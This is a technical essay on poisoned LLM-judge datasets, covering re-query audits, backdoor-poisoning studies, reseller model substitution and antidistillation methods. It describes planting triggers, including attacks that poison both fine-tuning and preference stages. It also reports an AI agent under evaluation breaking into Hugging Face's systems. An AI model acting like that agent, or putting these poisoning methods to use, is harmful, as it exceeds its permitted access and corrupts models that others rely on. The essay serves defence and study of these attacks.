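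Certification has a similar limit. The NSA guidance suggests that buyers demand a formal statement that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a builder deceived by a compromised teacher could sign that in good faith. The guidance also concedes that some of its measures depend on curators recognising malicious edits, and that subtle changes that look valid to a human reader are harder to stop.

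### Sending records back to the teacher

Hashes and signatures can't help a developer who has a suspect file but no trusted original. If the dataset lists its teacher model, the developer can test the verdicts directly with a re-query audit.

1. The auditor picks records at random after the file is final, so that an attacker can't know which ones to leave alone.
2. The auditor sends each one to the named teacher with the original grading prompt and settings.
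3. The auditor compares the new verdicts with the recorded ones and reads the records that disagree.

If an attacker altered a share $p$ of the records, a random sample of $n$ includes at least one altered record with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of records are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of including at least one of them. If 0.25% are altered, the chance falls to 53%, and the auditor would need about 1,200 records to get back to 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires a sample of about $3/p$ records, where $p$ is the fraction altered.

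The share of poisoned records matters more than the size of the dataset. This favours the attacker if a fixed number of poisoned records is enough to plant a backdoor. For example, 250 altered records make up 0.25% of a dataset of 100,000 but only 0.025% of a dataset of a million, where the auditor would need a sample of about 12,000.

Grading a dataset again is usually affordable. *How2Everything* paid about a fifth of a cent per check with GPT-5. At that price, checking 12,000 records would cost about 26 dollars and checking 100,000 a little over 200 dollars, although long critiques would raise the cost. It is harder to decide what it means when a new verdict disagrees with the original.

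A teacher model does not always give the same record the same score. Suppose it gives a typical record its usual score 90% of the time and a neighbouring score 10% of the time. The recorded verdict is one of these scores, so a single new verdict will disagree with it $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. In a sample of 300 records with three altered, the auditor would expect about 53 disagreements from the 297 unaltered records alone.

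Asking the teacher ten times about each record makes the altered ones easier to detect. The auditor now flags a record only if the recorded verdict never appears among the ten new answers. This test flags an honest record only if its verdict was the unusual one and the teacher never repeats it, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.9^{10}$, or 3.5%. If the false verdict is a 5 that the teacher would give only 1% of the time, the test flags $0.99^{10}$, or 90%, of the altered records. The auditor then has to read about ten honest records and two or three altered ones. If the altered ones all score 5 and contain the same odd word, the attack should be easy to recognise.

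Smaller edits are harder to catch. If an attacker changed only 4s to 5s, and the teacher would have given those responses a 5 on 10% of attempts, the same test would flag 35% of the edits. Tong and colleagues' most effective attacks altered records with any score below 5, so their results don't show whether such mild edits would plant a trigger as well. The audit would also miss a trigger added only to responses that already deserved a 5, but that attack barely worked in their experiments.

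Sampling can also mislead if an auditor looks at the results after each batch before deciding whether to continue, because repeated looks raise the chance of stopping on a batch with unusually few false verdicts. *SIEVE*, a proposal for certifying datasets of computer code, uses confidence sequences, which are error bounds that remain valid however often someone looks at the results. Several teams could use the same method to pool their checks of a judge dataset and publish a joint upper limit on the proportion of false verdicts.

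The audit doesn't work for some datasets. The Feedback Collection, for example, has no grading requests to repeat, because its script set the scores in advance. If an auditor asked GPT-4 to grade those records, many of its scores would differ from the recorded ones even if nobody had tampered with the file.

The teacher may also be unavailable by the time of an audit, and a successor may disagree with an old verdict even if nobody tampered with it. Open-weight teachers such as GPT-OSS-120B avoid this problem, because an auditor can run the same weights years later. A builder who uses a commercial teacher could run the audit on the day of publication, while the model is still available, and include the repeated answers in the signed run record.

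The audit cannot detect a compromised teacher, because the auditor would be querying the same model. If the model favours a company's products, it will favour them again, and the verdicts will match. SLSA describes an equivalent check for software, in which independent groups rebuild a program from its source code and compare the results. This exposes tampering during the original build but not malicious source code, which every rebuild would reproduce. A dishonest relay is easier to expose, provided the auditor queries the model's maker directly.

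### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Users of public judge datasets mainly needed to know whether the agent had altered any hosted files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said the company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the break-in had affected customer data. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same a few days later.

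According to a later, fuller account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity tests. The company reported no effect on any other public dataset. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face revised details after publication, including the length of the attack and the description of the datasets.

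Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone poisoned a judge dataset. In the first disclosure, however, Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages were clean, while for public datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Hugging Face counts more than 1.5 million datasets on its site, and many of them change legitimately every day. Without a signed original of each, it would be difficult to tell an intruder's edit from an owner's update.

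If the intruder had edited a judge dataset, developers who loaded the latest version would have trained on the altered records. Those who had already pinned an earlier commit would have kept the old version, and recomputing the file's hash would have exposed any different content served under the old identifier. A builder's signature would also have remained reliable if the private key was stored outside Hugging Face, but the "Verified" mark would have been weaker evidence because Hugging Face, the compromised company, displays it.

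The same precautions let a developer check the company's statement today. Someone who saved a dataset's hash in June can download that version again and check in seconds whether its hash matches. A developer without an earlier hash or copy has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

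## How far one poisoned dataset reaches across judges and the models they train

If the intruder at Hugging Face had altered a judge dataset without anyone noticing, the harm would have depended on who used the file. Some developers would have trained judges on it. Others would have merged it into a larger collection or trained a chatbot directly on the verdicts.

### Where two public datasets went

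Both sizes of Prometheus were trained on the Feedback Collection, and *Codifying the Judge* later used pairs from it. If that dataset were poisoned, switching to a different base model would offer little protection, because Tong and colleagues planted their rare-word trigger in models from three families.

UltraFeedback is more widely used. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes how its four responses to each prompt came from a pool of 17 models, and how GPT-4 rated all 255,864 responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

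The builders released a reward model, UltraRM, along with the dataset. A team at Hugging Face turned the scores into about 63,000 pairs of responses to train the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the team used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

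Researchers still use this data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on the Zephyr pairs, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses UltraFeedback with Qwen3 models, which were released long after the dataset.

A copied dataset can be copied again. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists three versions by the company Argilla, each built on the one before. The first turns the ratings into pairs, the second removes prompts that overlap with a benchmark, and the third keeps all the rejected responses instead of one. If a preferred response were poisoned, the third version would repeat it in up to three pairs.

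Exposure also depends on which parts of a record a project uses. Zephyr's developers used the overall score, while *Alignment Data Map* averages the four ratings and *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) applies a cut-off to each rating separately. An attacker who changed only the overall scores would have reached Zephyr but not the other two. Lan and colleagues took only questions from Auto-J, another judge dataset with GPT-4 critiques, and had other models write new responses and critiques. Such reuse could carry over a trigger hidden in a question, but not the false verdict.

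### A scoring fault in UltraFeedback

An accident in 2023 shows how easily bad verdicts can spread. Argilla, a data annotation company, was preparing UltraFeedback to train its own chatbot, Notus. Its staff sorted the responses by score and found hundreds with an overall score of 10 beside a highly negative critique. They eventually narrowed the problem to about 2,000 records.

Argilla didn't explain the cause in its announcement, though software that recorded a 1 as a 10 would produce this pattern. The faulty records resembled the ones Tong and colleagues later made on purpose, in which a critical assessment ends with full marks.

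By then, Hugging Face had already trained Zephyr on the overall scores. Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's builders and told the Zephyr team, which ran an extra experiment to check Argilla's alternative way of choosing the preferred responses. Argilla also says the Allen Institute for AI used UltraFeedback for its Tulu family of models, but doesn't say which scores the developers relied on.

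The 2,000 records made up only about 0.8% of the responses, but turning scores into pairs could have raised their share to about 3%. Each prompt had four responses, and one mistakenly scored 10 would be chosen as the best unless another also had a 10. If the errors fell on different prompts, a bad answer would have been the preferred one in up to 2,000 of Zephyr's 63,000 pairs. An attacker who gave altered responses the top score would increase their share in the same way.

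Zephyr's benchmark results gave little reason for suspicion. Argilla trained Notus, released on 1 December 2023, with Zephyr's recipe but chose the preferred responses by the average of the four ratings. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 on MT-Bench against Zephyr's 7.34. These figures don't isolate the effect of the fault, because Argilla's method changed the preferred response in about half of all pairs.

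Disagreement in the data would also have helped hide the errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that human agreement with UltraFeedback's preferences was only 59% to 68%. Reversing 3% of the verdicts could lower agreement by about 3 points at most.

Argilla had read UltraFeedback closely enough to find one fault, but it missed a second and passed it on to its own model, Notus. UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, so models trained on the dataset had already seen some of the test. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out after Argilla had trained Notus.

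Neither fault was an attack, and the mistaken scores had no known trigger in common, so we can't tell from this case whether a backdoor would persist through the same copying and training. The case does show that correcting the original file is not enough. Anyone who had already copied the data or trained on it would have to do so again with the corrected file, and without lineage records nobody could be sure of finding all of those users.

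### Whether the number or the share of poisoned records matters

Developers often combine a public dataset with others. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 records in a judge dataset of 100,000, and a developer then adds 900,000 clean records. There are still 1,000 poisoned records, but the poison rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Two studies suggest different answers about how much this would weaken the attack.

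In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding poisoned documents meant to make the models write gibberish in response to a trigger. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

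The researchers' fine-tuning tests are closer to how developers train judges. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. At all three sizes, attack success passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned records. They also fitted a formula to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned records:

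$$\text{attack success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

According to this formula, growing the dataset from 100,000 records to a million would raise the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success from about 37 to 39. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 in the experiments, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly the number grows than to its exact value. A million records is beyond the range tested, and the researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well.

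Draganov and colleagues found a different pattern for Phantom Transfer, in which a teacher's hidden preference affects the wording of all its answers. They taught Gemma 3 to favour Catholicism using either 2,000 poisoned records and 3,000 clean ones or 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Poisoned records made up 40% of both datasets, and the larger one worked no better. However, it was only twice the size of the smaller one, whereas Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets varied in size by a factor of 100.

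The two findings lead to different predictions for a developer who reuses the dataset of 100,000:

| Use of the dataset | Poisoned records | Share | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all of it | 1,000 | 1% | Attack works | Starting point for comparison |
| Mix it into a million records | 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost no change | Much weaker |
| Take a random sample of 5,000 | About 50 | 1% | May fail | Little change |

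Developers of open judges assemble large pools of examples and sometimes keep only part of them. Xu and colleagues assembled 2.5 million samples, of which 1,000 poisoned records would make up 0.04%. Anugraha and colleagues kept 100,000 of 441,199 examples. If 1,000 of the original examples were poisoned, a random selection of that size would retain about 227 of them.

The attacks may differ because clean data counteracts a hidden preference but not a rare trigger. If the trigger is an unusual word, clean records almost never contain it, so adding 900,000 of them trains the judge further on ordinary scoring but provides almost no examples of the word beside an unpoisoned score. A hidden preference, by contrast, is a slight shift in everyday wording, and each clean answer pulls the student's wording back towards normal.

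If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned records should matter most when someone edits a dataset to reward a rare word, and their share of the dataset should matter most when a compromised teacher passes on a general bias. A common subject used as a trigger would fall somewhere between the two, because clean records on that subject would have untampered scores. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

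Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every poisoned record, they included one harmful request that lacked the trigger and that the model was meant to refuse. They enlarged the dataset with harmless instructions only, so the clean examples most relevant to the backdoor never outnumbered the poisoned ones.

*BadJudge* can't settle the question for judges, because its dataset was always the same size.

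The variety of the poisoned records may also matter. Wu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B to label posts about AI as negative. With 100 different poisoned posts among 10,000 records, or 1%, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. When they instead built the training set by repeating or paraphrasing a smaller collection of posts, the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time, even with 200 poisoned records, which were derived from only 50 posts. They suggest that the smaller collection covered too narrow a range of AI topics. They ran each test once, so some of the difference could be chance, though the gap is very large.

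Paraphrasing can also remove a trigger before it reaches a later dataset. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite poisoned exam questions. Rare-word triggers disappeared, but a trigger based on the topic of AI remained in at least 99.58% of the questions, and training on those rewritten questions still produced attack success above 99%. A developer who rewrites an old judge dataset before reusing it might therefore remove the rare-word trigger that worked best in *BadJudge* but keep a topic-based one.

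The order of training also matters. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama on the poisoned records first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, attack success fell almost to zero. When they mixed the two sets at random, the backdoor remained. Training a judge on an old public dataset and then on a large clean one may therefore give protection that mixing the two would not.

### From a reward model to the model it trains

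A poisoned judge would do more damage if the models it trains also learned the planted behaviour. None of the studies cited here trains several judges on one poisoned dataset and then uses those judges to train other models. The closest experiments use preference data that does not come from a judge dataset, and they test its effect on one trained model at a time.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied a common sequence of training stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers. Next, a reward model scores the model's own answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to earn higher scores. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written $\pi$, and PPO looks for the policy that maximises

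$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ for the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{start}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The researchers used Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The poisoning was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt ended with a trigger, an ordinary-sounding phrase. They poisoned the fine-tuning examples, the reward model's data or both, and checked how often the final model gave a harmful answer. The reward model learned from human preferences, not from a stronger model's verdicts.

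Neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) was enough to make the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number of records. But PPO with a clean reward model then reduced attack success almost to zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data also had almost no effect when the fine-tuning examples were clean.

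When the researchers poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the attack succeeded on the larger models. They describe the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, as entirely resistant. But in a figure caption, they name that same model as the one used to compare single and combined attacks, so it is unclear which model produced the results for poisoning only the reward model.

The poisoned reward model probably failed on its own because a policy earns reward only for answers it writes. A policy that refuses nearly every harmful request writes very few harmful answers for the reward model to reward, and the penalty term keeps it close to its starting behaviour. Poisoned fine-tuning examples make the policy write harmful answers, which the reward model can then reinforce.

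This would limit an attacker who controls only the data behind a judge. But a developer can use one dataset for both stages. UltraFeedback contains answers as well as scores, so a developer could fine-tune a model on the best-rated answers and train a reward model on the pairs. Any trigger in the data would then be present at both stages. That seems to matter, because when Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, the reward model's trigger had almost no effect on the final model.

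The outcome would also depend on where the trigger appears. In most of the *BadJudge* tests, the trigger was in the response, so a policy trained with such a judge would earn a high score by writing the trigger. The policy would be unlikely to produce a rare word by chance, but it might produce a rewarded style and then use it more and more, until anyone reading its answers would notice. This is an inference, since Tong and colleagues did not use their poisoned judges to train other models.

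Some developers compute the reward with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference data to poison. Developers lose this protection when a judge supplies the reward, as it did in *How2Everything*.

### When the verdicts train a model directly

Developers can also leave out the reward model. Hugging Face trained Zephyr by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the paired version of UltraFeedback as widely used for this kind of training. With DPO, a false verdict in the dataset trains the chatbot directly, without passing through another judge.

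In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, this route was much easier to attack. The table gives their results for Qwen3 1.7B, the model that resisted the attack through PPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers conclude that an attacker does better by dividing a fixed amount of poison between the two stages. But their percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, and 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 23 records, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing a fixed number of records would help.

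A backdoor planted during DPO was also harder to remove. The researchers trained a Llama model in three stages: fine-tuning, DPO and then PPO. A clean DPO stage largely suppressed a backdoor planted in the fine-tuning examples, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into the PPO stage, where the reward model was also poisoned.

Wu and colleagues had much less success with DPO. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that, for prompts about AI, the preferred answer was negative about AI. They measured which answer the model favoured in the poisoned training pairs and what it wrote in response to new prompts about AI.

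| Model | Favours the poisoned answer, before → after | Writes a negative answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

The models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly but acted on it only some of the time. The researchers' suggested explanation is that DPO depends on the difference between two probabilities. For each pair, the model favours the poisoned answer when

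$$m(x) = \log p(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

is positive. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of one in a billion and the rejected answer one in ten billion. Then $m(x)$ is positive, but the model will almost always write something else.

Memorisation may explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the preference on pairs the models had trained on, but the behaviour on new prompts. Sanderson and colleagues' attack may have worked better with less poison because its trigger was a fixed phrase, which is probably easier to learn than a broad subject. Their planted behaviour was also different.

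The first measurement may matter more than the second for a judge, because a pairwise judge chooses between two given answers. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the preference also holds for new pairs. If it does, the same poisoned data could make a judge reliably biased while a chatbot trained on it showed the bias only occasionally, so testing the chatbot would be a poor way to detect the poisoning.

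## Whether dataset builders can trust the teacher they query

A dataset can contain false verdicts from the start if the teacher's answers are not what the builder thinks they are. A builder who sends a grading request to a model over the internet gets back text, a model name and a count of the tokens to pay for. The service supplies all three, so it could return an answer from the wrong model with the right name and a plausible token count.

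A dataset can be damaged even if no one intends to plant a backdoor in the judge trained on it. The company that owns the teacher model may want to stop others from copying it, and a reseller can save money by passing requests to a cheaper model.

### Claude as another company's grader

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Some were rubric-based grading tasks that Anthropic said "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

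This account comes from an interested party. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an outside assessment, describes DeepSeek's use as quite small and predicts that it will have a negligible effect on the company's next model. It suggests that a small team was trying out rubrics, and describes live reinforcement learning as very unlikely because the requests came from so many scattered accounts. The other two companies collected far more. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have had 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably.

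However, 150,000 exchanges is a lot for training a judge, since the whole Feedback Collection has 100,000 records. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges were grading tasks, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek trained a judge on the results.

The case also matters to builders who have done nothing wrong, because their traffic may look like a distillation attack. Anthropic lists the signs as huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. Making a judge dataset means sending the same grading prompt tens of thousands of times, each time with a different response to grade. Providers' terms have long banned using their models' outputs to build competing models, although Interconnects reported no known action against smaller developers. If a provider starts treating such traffic as hostile, it may not tell the customer.

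### Why a reseller needs separate trust

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the three companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic applied countermeasures to those accounts, the unrelated customers would presumably get the altered or restricted answers too.

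A reseller can also read and change every prompt and answer. Encryption protects the customer's connection to the reseller and the reseller's connection to the provider, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an intermediary holds the full prompt and answer in plain text while handling a request. Trusting OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore no reason to trust a site that resells their models.

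Researchers often use such sites. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked at papers from two leading conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet. Of these, 21 used what they call a shadow API, a reseller that gets around the provider's regional restrictions and doesn't document where it sends requests. By searching other code for the resellers' addresses, they identified 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared, so work that relied on those four could not be repeated with the same supplier. The definition excludes OpenRouter because it discloses its routing.

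### What audits of resold models have found

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three of these services, for 24 combinations in all. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the replies were unusually far from the official ones. At two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

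The researchers also ran the tool on six services of their own, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. If those rates carry over, false flags would explain about one of the 11 failures. Saving money doesn't explain all of them either, because in four cases the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini.

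A correct fingerprint also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% when the researchers queried Google directly. They couldn't determine why. A judge dataset made through one of those services could be labeled with the right teacher and still contain verdicts that the teacher would not normally give.

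In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at 20 resellers, half of which charged less than the official price. For both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they chose 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times through the reseller and five times through the official service, then looked for a statistically significant difference in accuracy.

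Seven of the ten cheap resellers were flagged, compared with two of the ten others. With so few services, the gap between the groups could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). The loss of accuracy varied greatly. At one cheap reseller, Claude Opus 5 got 40.9% of the answers right, compared with its official score of 100%, while another reseller's GPT-6 Astra scored only 5.6 points below the official score. The sample was not random, and a flag doesn't prove substitution, since added instructions, different settings or refusals can also lower accuracy.

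A reseller that passes a test may not pass it later. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. One reseller that charged the official price delivered GPT-6 Astra at 99.2% accuracy in the first round, but in the second its accuracy was 24.8 points below that of the official service. A builder who tests a reseller once and then generates 100,000 verdicts over the following month won't know whether the service changed after the test.

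The same study found a discrepancy that matters more for hidden influence. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The resellers may have falsified the counts or added their own text to each request. The researchers could not tell which, because they could not see what the resellers sent on. Added text would be a risk because, in Phantom Transfer, a hidden system prompt was enough to give the teacher its preference.

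### Small changes that these tests would miss

Auditors designed these tests to catch resellers who cut costs, and a reseller saves enough to make this worthwhile only by replacing a good share of the answers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, an idea that Wu and colleagues built on. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. Model Equality Testing checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. The table gives the error rates of several tests.

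| Test | What the researchers tried to detect | False alarms | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Another model answering every request | 3% | 95% |
| Model Equality Testing, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Another model answering every request | 4.67% | 81.33% |
| *KBF* | 155 substitutions | None in 16 honest controls | All |
| *API-TAIL* | Another model answering 10% of requests | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |
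| Wu and colleagues, simulation | Claude Haiku 4.5 replacing Opus 5 in 10% of answers | None | 94.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, simulation | GPT-6 Luna replacing Astra in 25% of answers | None | 4.0% |

*KBF* raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but with so few controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that a determined cheat can also train a weaker model to imitate the expected fingerprint.

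Poisoning a judge dataset would require changing far fewer answers. In *BadJudge*, altering 1% of the records was enough. One of Wu and colleagues' comparisons used 125 answers, so a 1% change would affect one or two of them and move accuracy by about a percentage point, well below the smallest drop they flagged. A dishonest reseller could also leave the answers to every test question unchanged and alter only the verdicts on responses containing the trigger. A re-query audit is therefore a better check for poisoning than any fingerprint.

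Wu and colleagues mention two proposals that would give builders more direct evidence. In one, the provider signs each answer so the customer can detect later changes. In the other, the reseller runs its software in protected hardware that the customer can verify before sending anything. Both need the provider or reseller to cooperate, and neither would help if the provider itself altered the answers.

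### Altering answers to hinder copying

Researchers have developed several ways for a provider to produce answers that remain useful to a reader but make poor training data, an aim they call antidistillation. Most of this work concerns the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.

Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the unknown student and estimates how much harm each possible next token $v$ would do if the student trained on it. The teacher then favours the harmful tokens. In simplified form, it picks its next token with probability

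$$p'(v) \propto p_T(v)\,e^{\lambda d(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ is its normal probability, $d(v)$ is the estimated harm and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda = 0$, the teacher writes normally. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, report that the method often produces ungrammatical text, nonsense words and repeated loops, which a smaller model could find and filter out. Their own alternative deletes sentences in which the teacher plans or checks its work and leaves the final answer alone. Students still learned less from the shortened text, and the gaps are harder to notice than nonsense.

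Trace rewriting uses another model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning, without changing the teacher itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rewriting instructions, measured how badly small student models did after training on the rewritten text, and used the scores to ask for better instructions. The best version cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving them below 20% on two sets of maths problems. Paraphrasing the rewritten text before training made the students do even worse.

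The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter was the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A frontier provider probably wouldn't see this gain, because it would have no stronger model to correct its best one.

A cruder approach is to give deliberately wrong answers to some requests. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared this with paraphrasing and removing the reasoning, using Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The teacher generated the wrong answers, under instructions to reach a false conclusion in its usual style.

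| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's maths score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Share of the teacher's own maths score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| 5% wrong | 66.6% | 7.84 | 3.8% |
| 30% wrong | 66.6% | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 7.74 | 83.9% |

Wrong answers hurt the provider's customers more than the student. The student lost about one point in maths even when 30% of its training answers were wrong. Removing the reasoning worked, but it made the service nearly useless for maths.

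Jiang picked the wrong answers at random, so unlike the altered records in *BadJudge*, they had nothing in common for the student to learn. Jiang's results therefore don't show that judges can tolerate false verdicts.

None of these experiments used judge data. But critiques, like reasoning, explain how the teacher reached its result, and Prometheus did much worse when trained without them. A provider that wanted to spoil judge datasets would therefore do better to weaken the critiques than to falsify a few scores. Interconnects points out that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse for no obvious reason, so a poor judge would not be evidence of sabotage, and the builder might never suspect it.

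### What providers are known to do

Researchers have studied sabotaged answers, but companies don't necessarily use them. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. It gave no details at the time.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. According to 许's Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the main methods are restricting access to the reasoning Claude writes before answering, blocking attempts to extract it, and setting tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. Anthropic concentrates on reasoning because student models learn more from it than from summaries. In the company's own tests, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning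 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a mixture of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports one of its results, from an internal test in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

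These measures withhold or summarise text, and none is described as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. They should have little effect on most judge datasets, because the critique and verdict are part of the visible answer. A request to explain a grade in detail could conceivably be mistaken for an extraction attempt, but the builder would then normally get a refusal rather than a false score.

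One provider is known to have built deliberate falsehood into a product. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that the company confirmed the leak. The code included a setting that made Anthropic's server add descriptions of non-existent tools to a request, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a model would also record the fakes. The setting had to be switched on, and the leak doesn't show how often it was. The fake tools had nothing to do with grading, but because of them a builder can no longer assume that everything in a provider's traffic is there in good faith.

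### Marks that reveal a student's teacher

A provider can also mark its text so that any student trained on it carries the mark. Ma and colleagues used the rewriting model to insert an arbitrary association between two phrases into 10% of the teacher's reasoning. The provider can then test a suspect model by mentioning the first phrase and checking whether the model responds with the second.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms, 5 / 20 questions |
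|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% / 0% |

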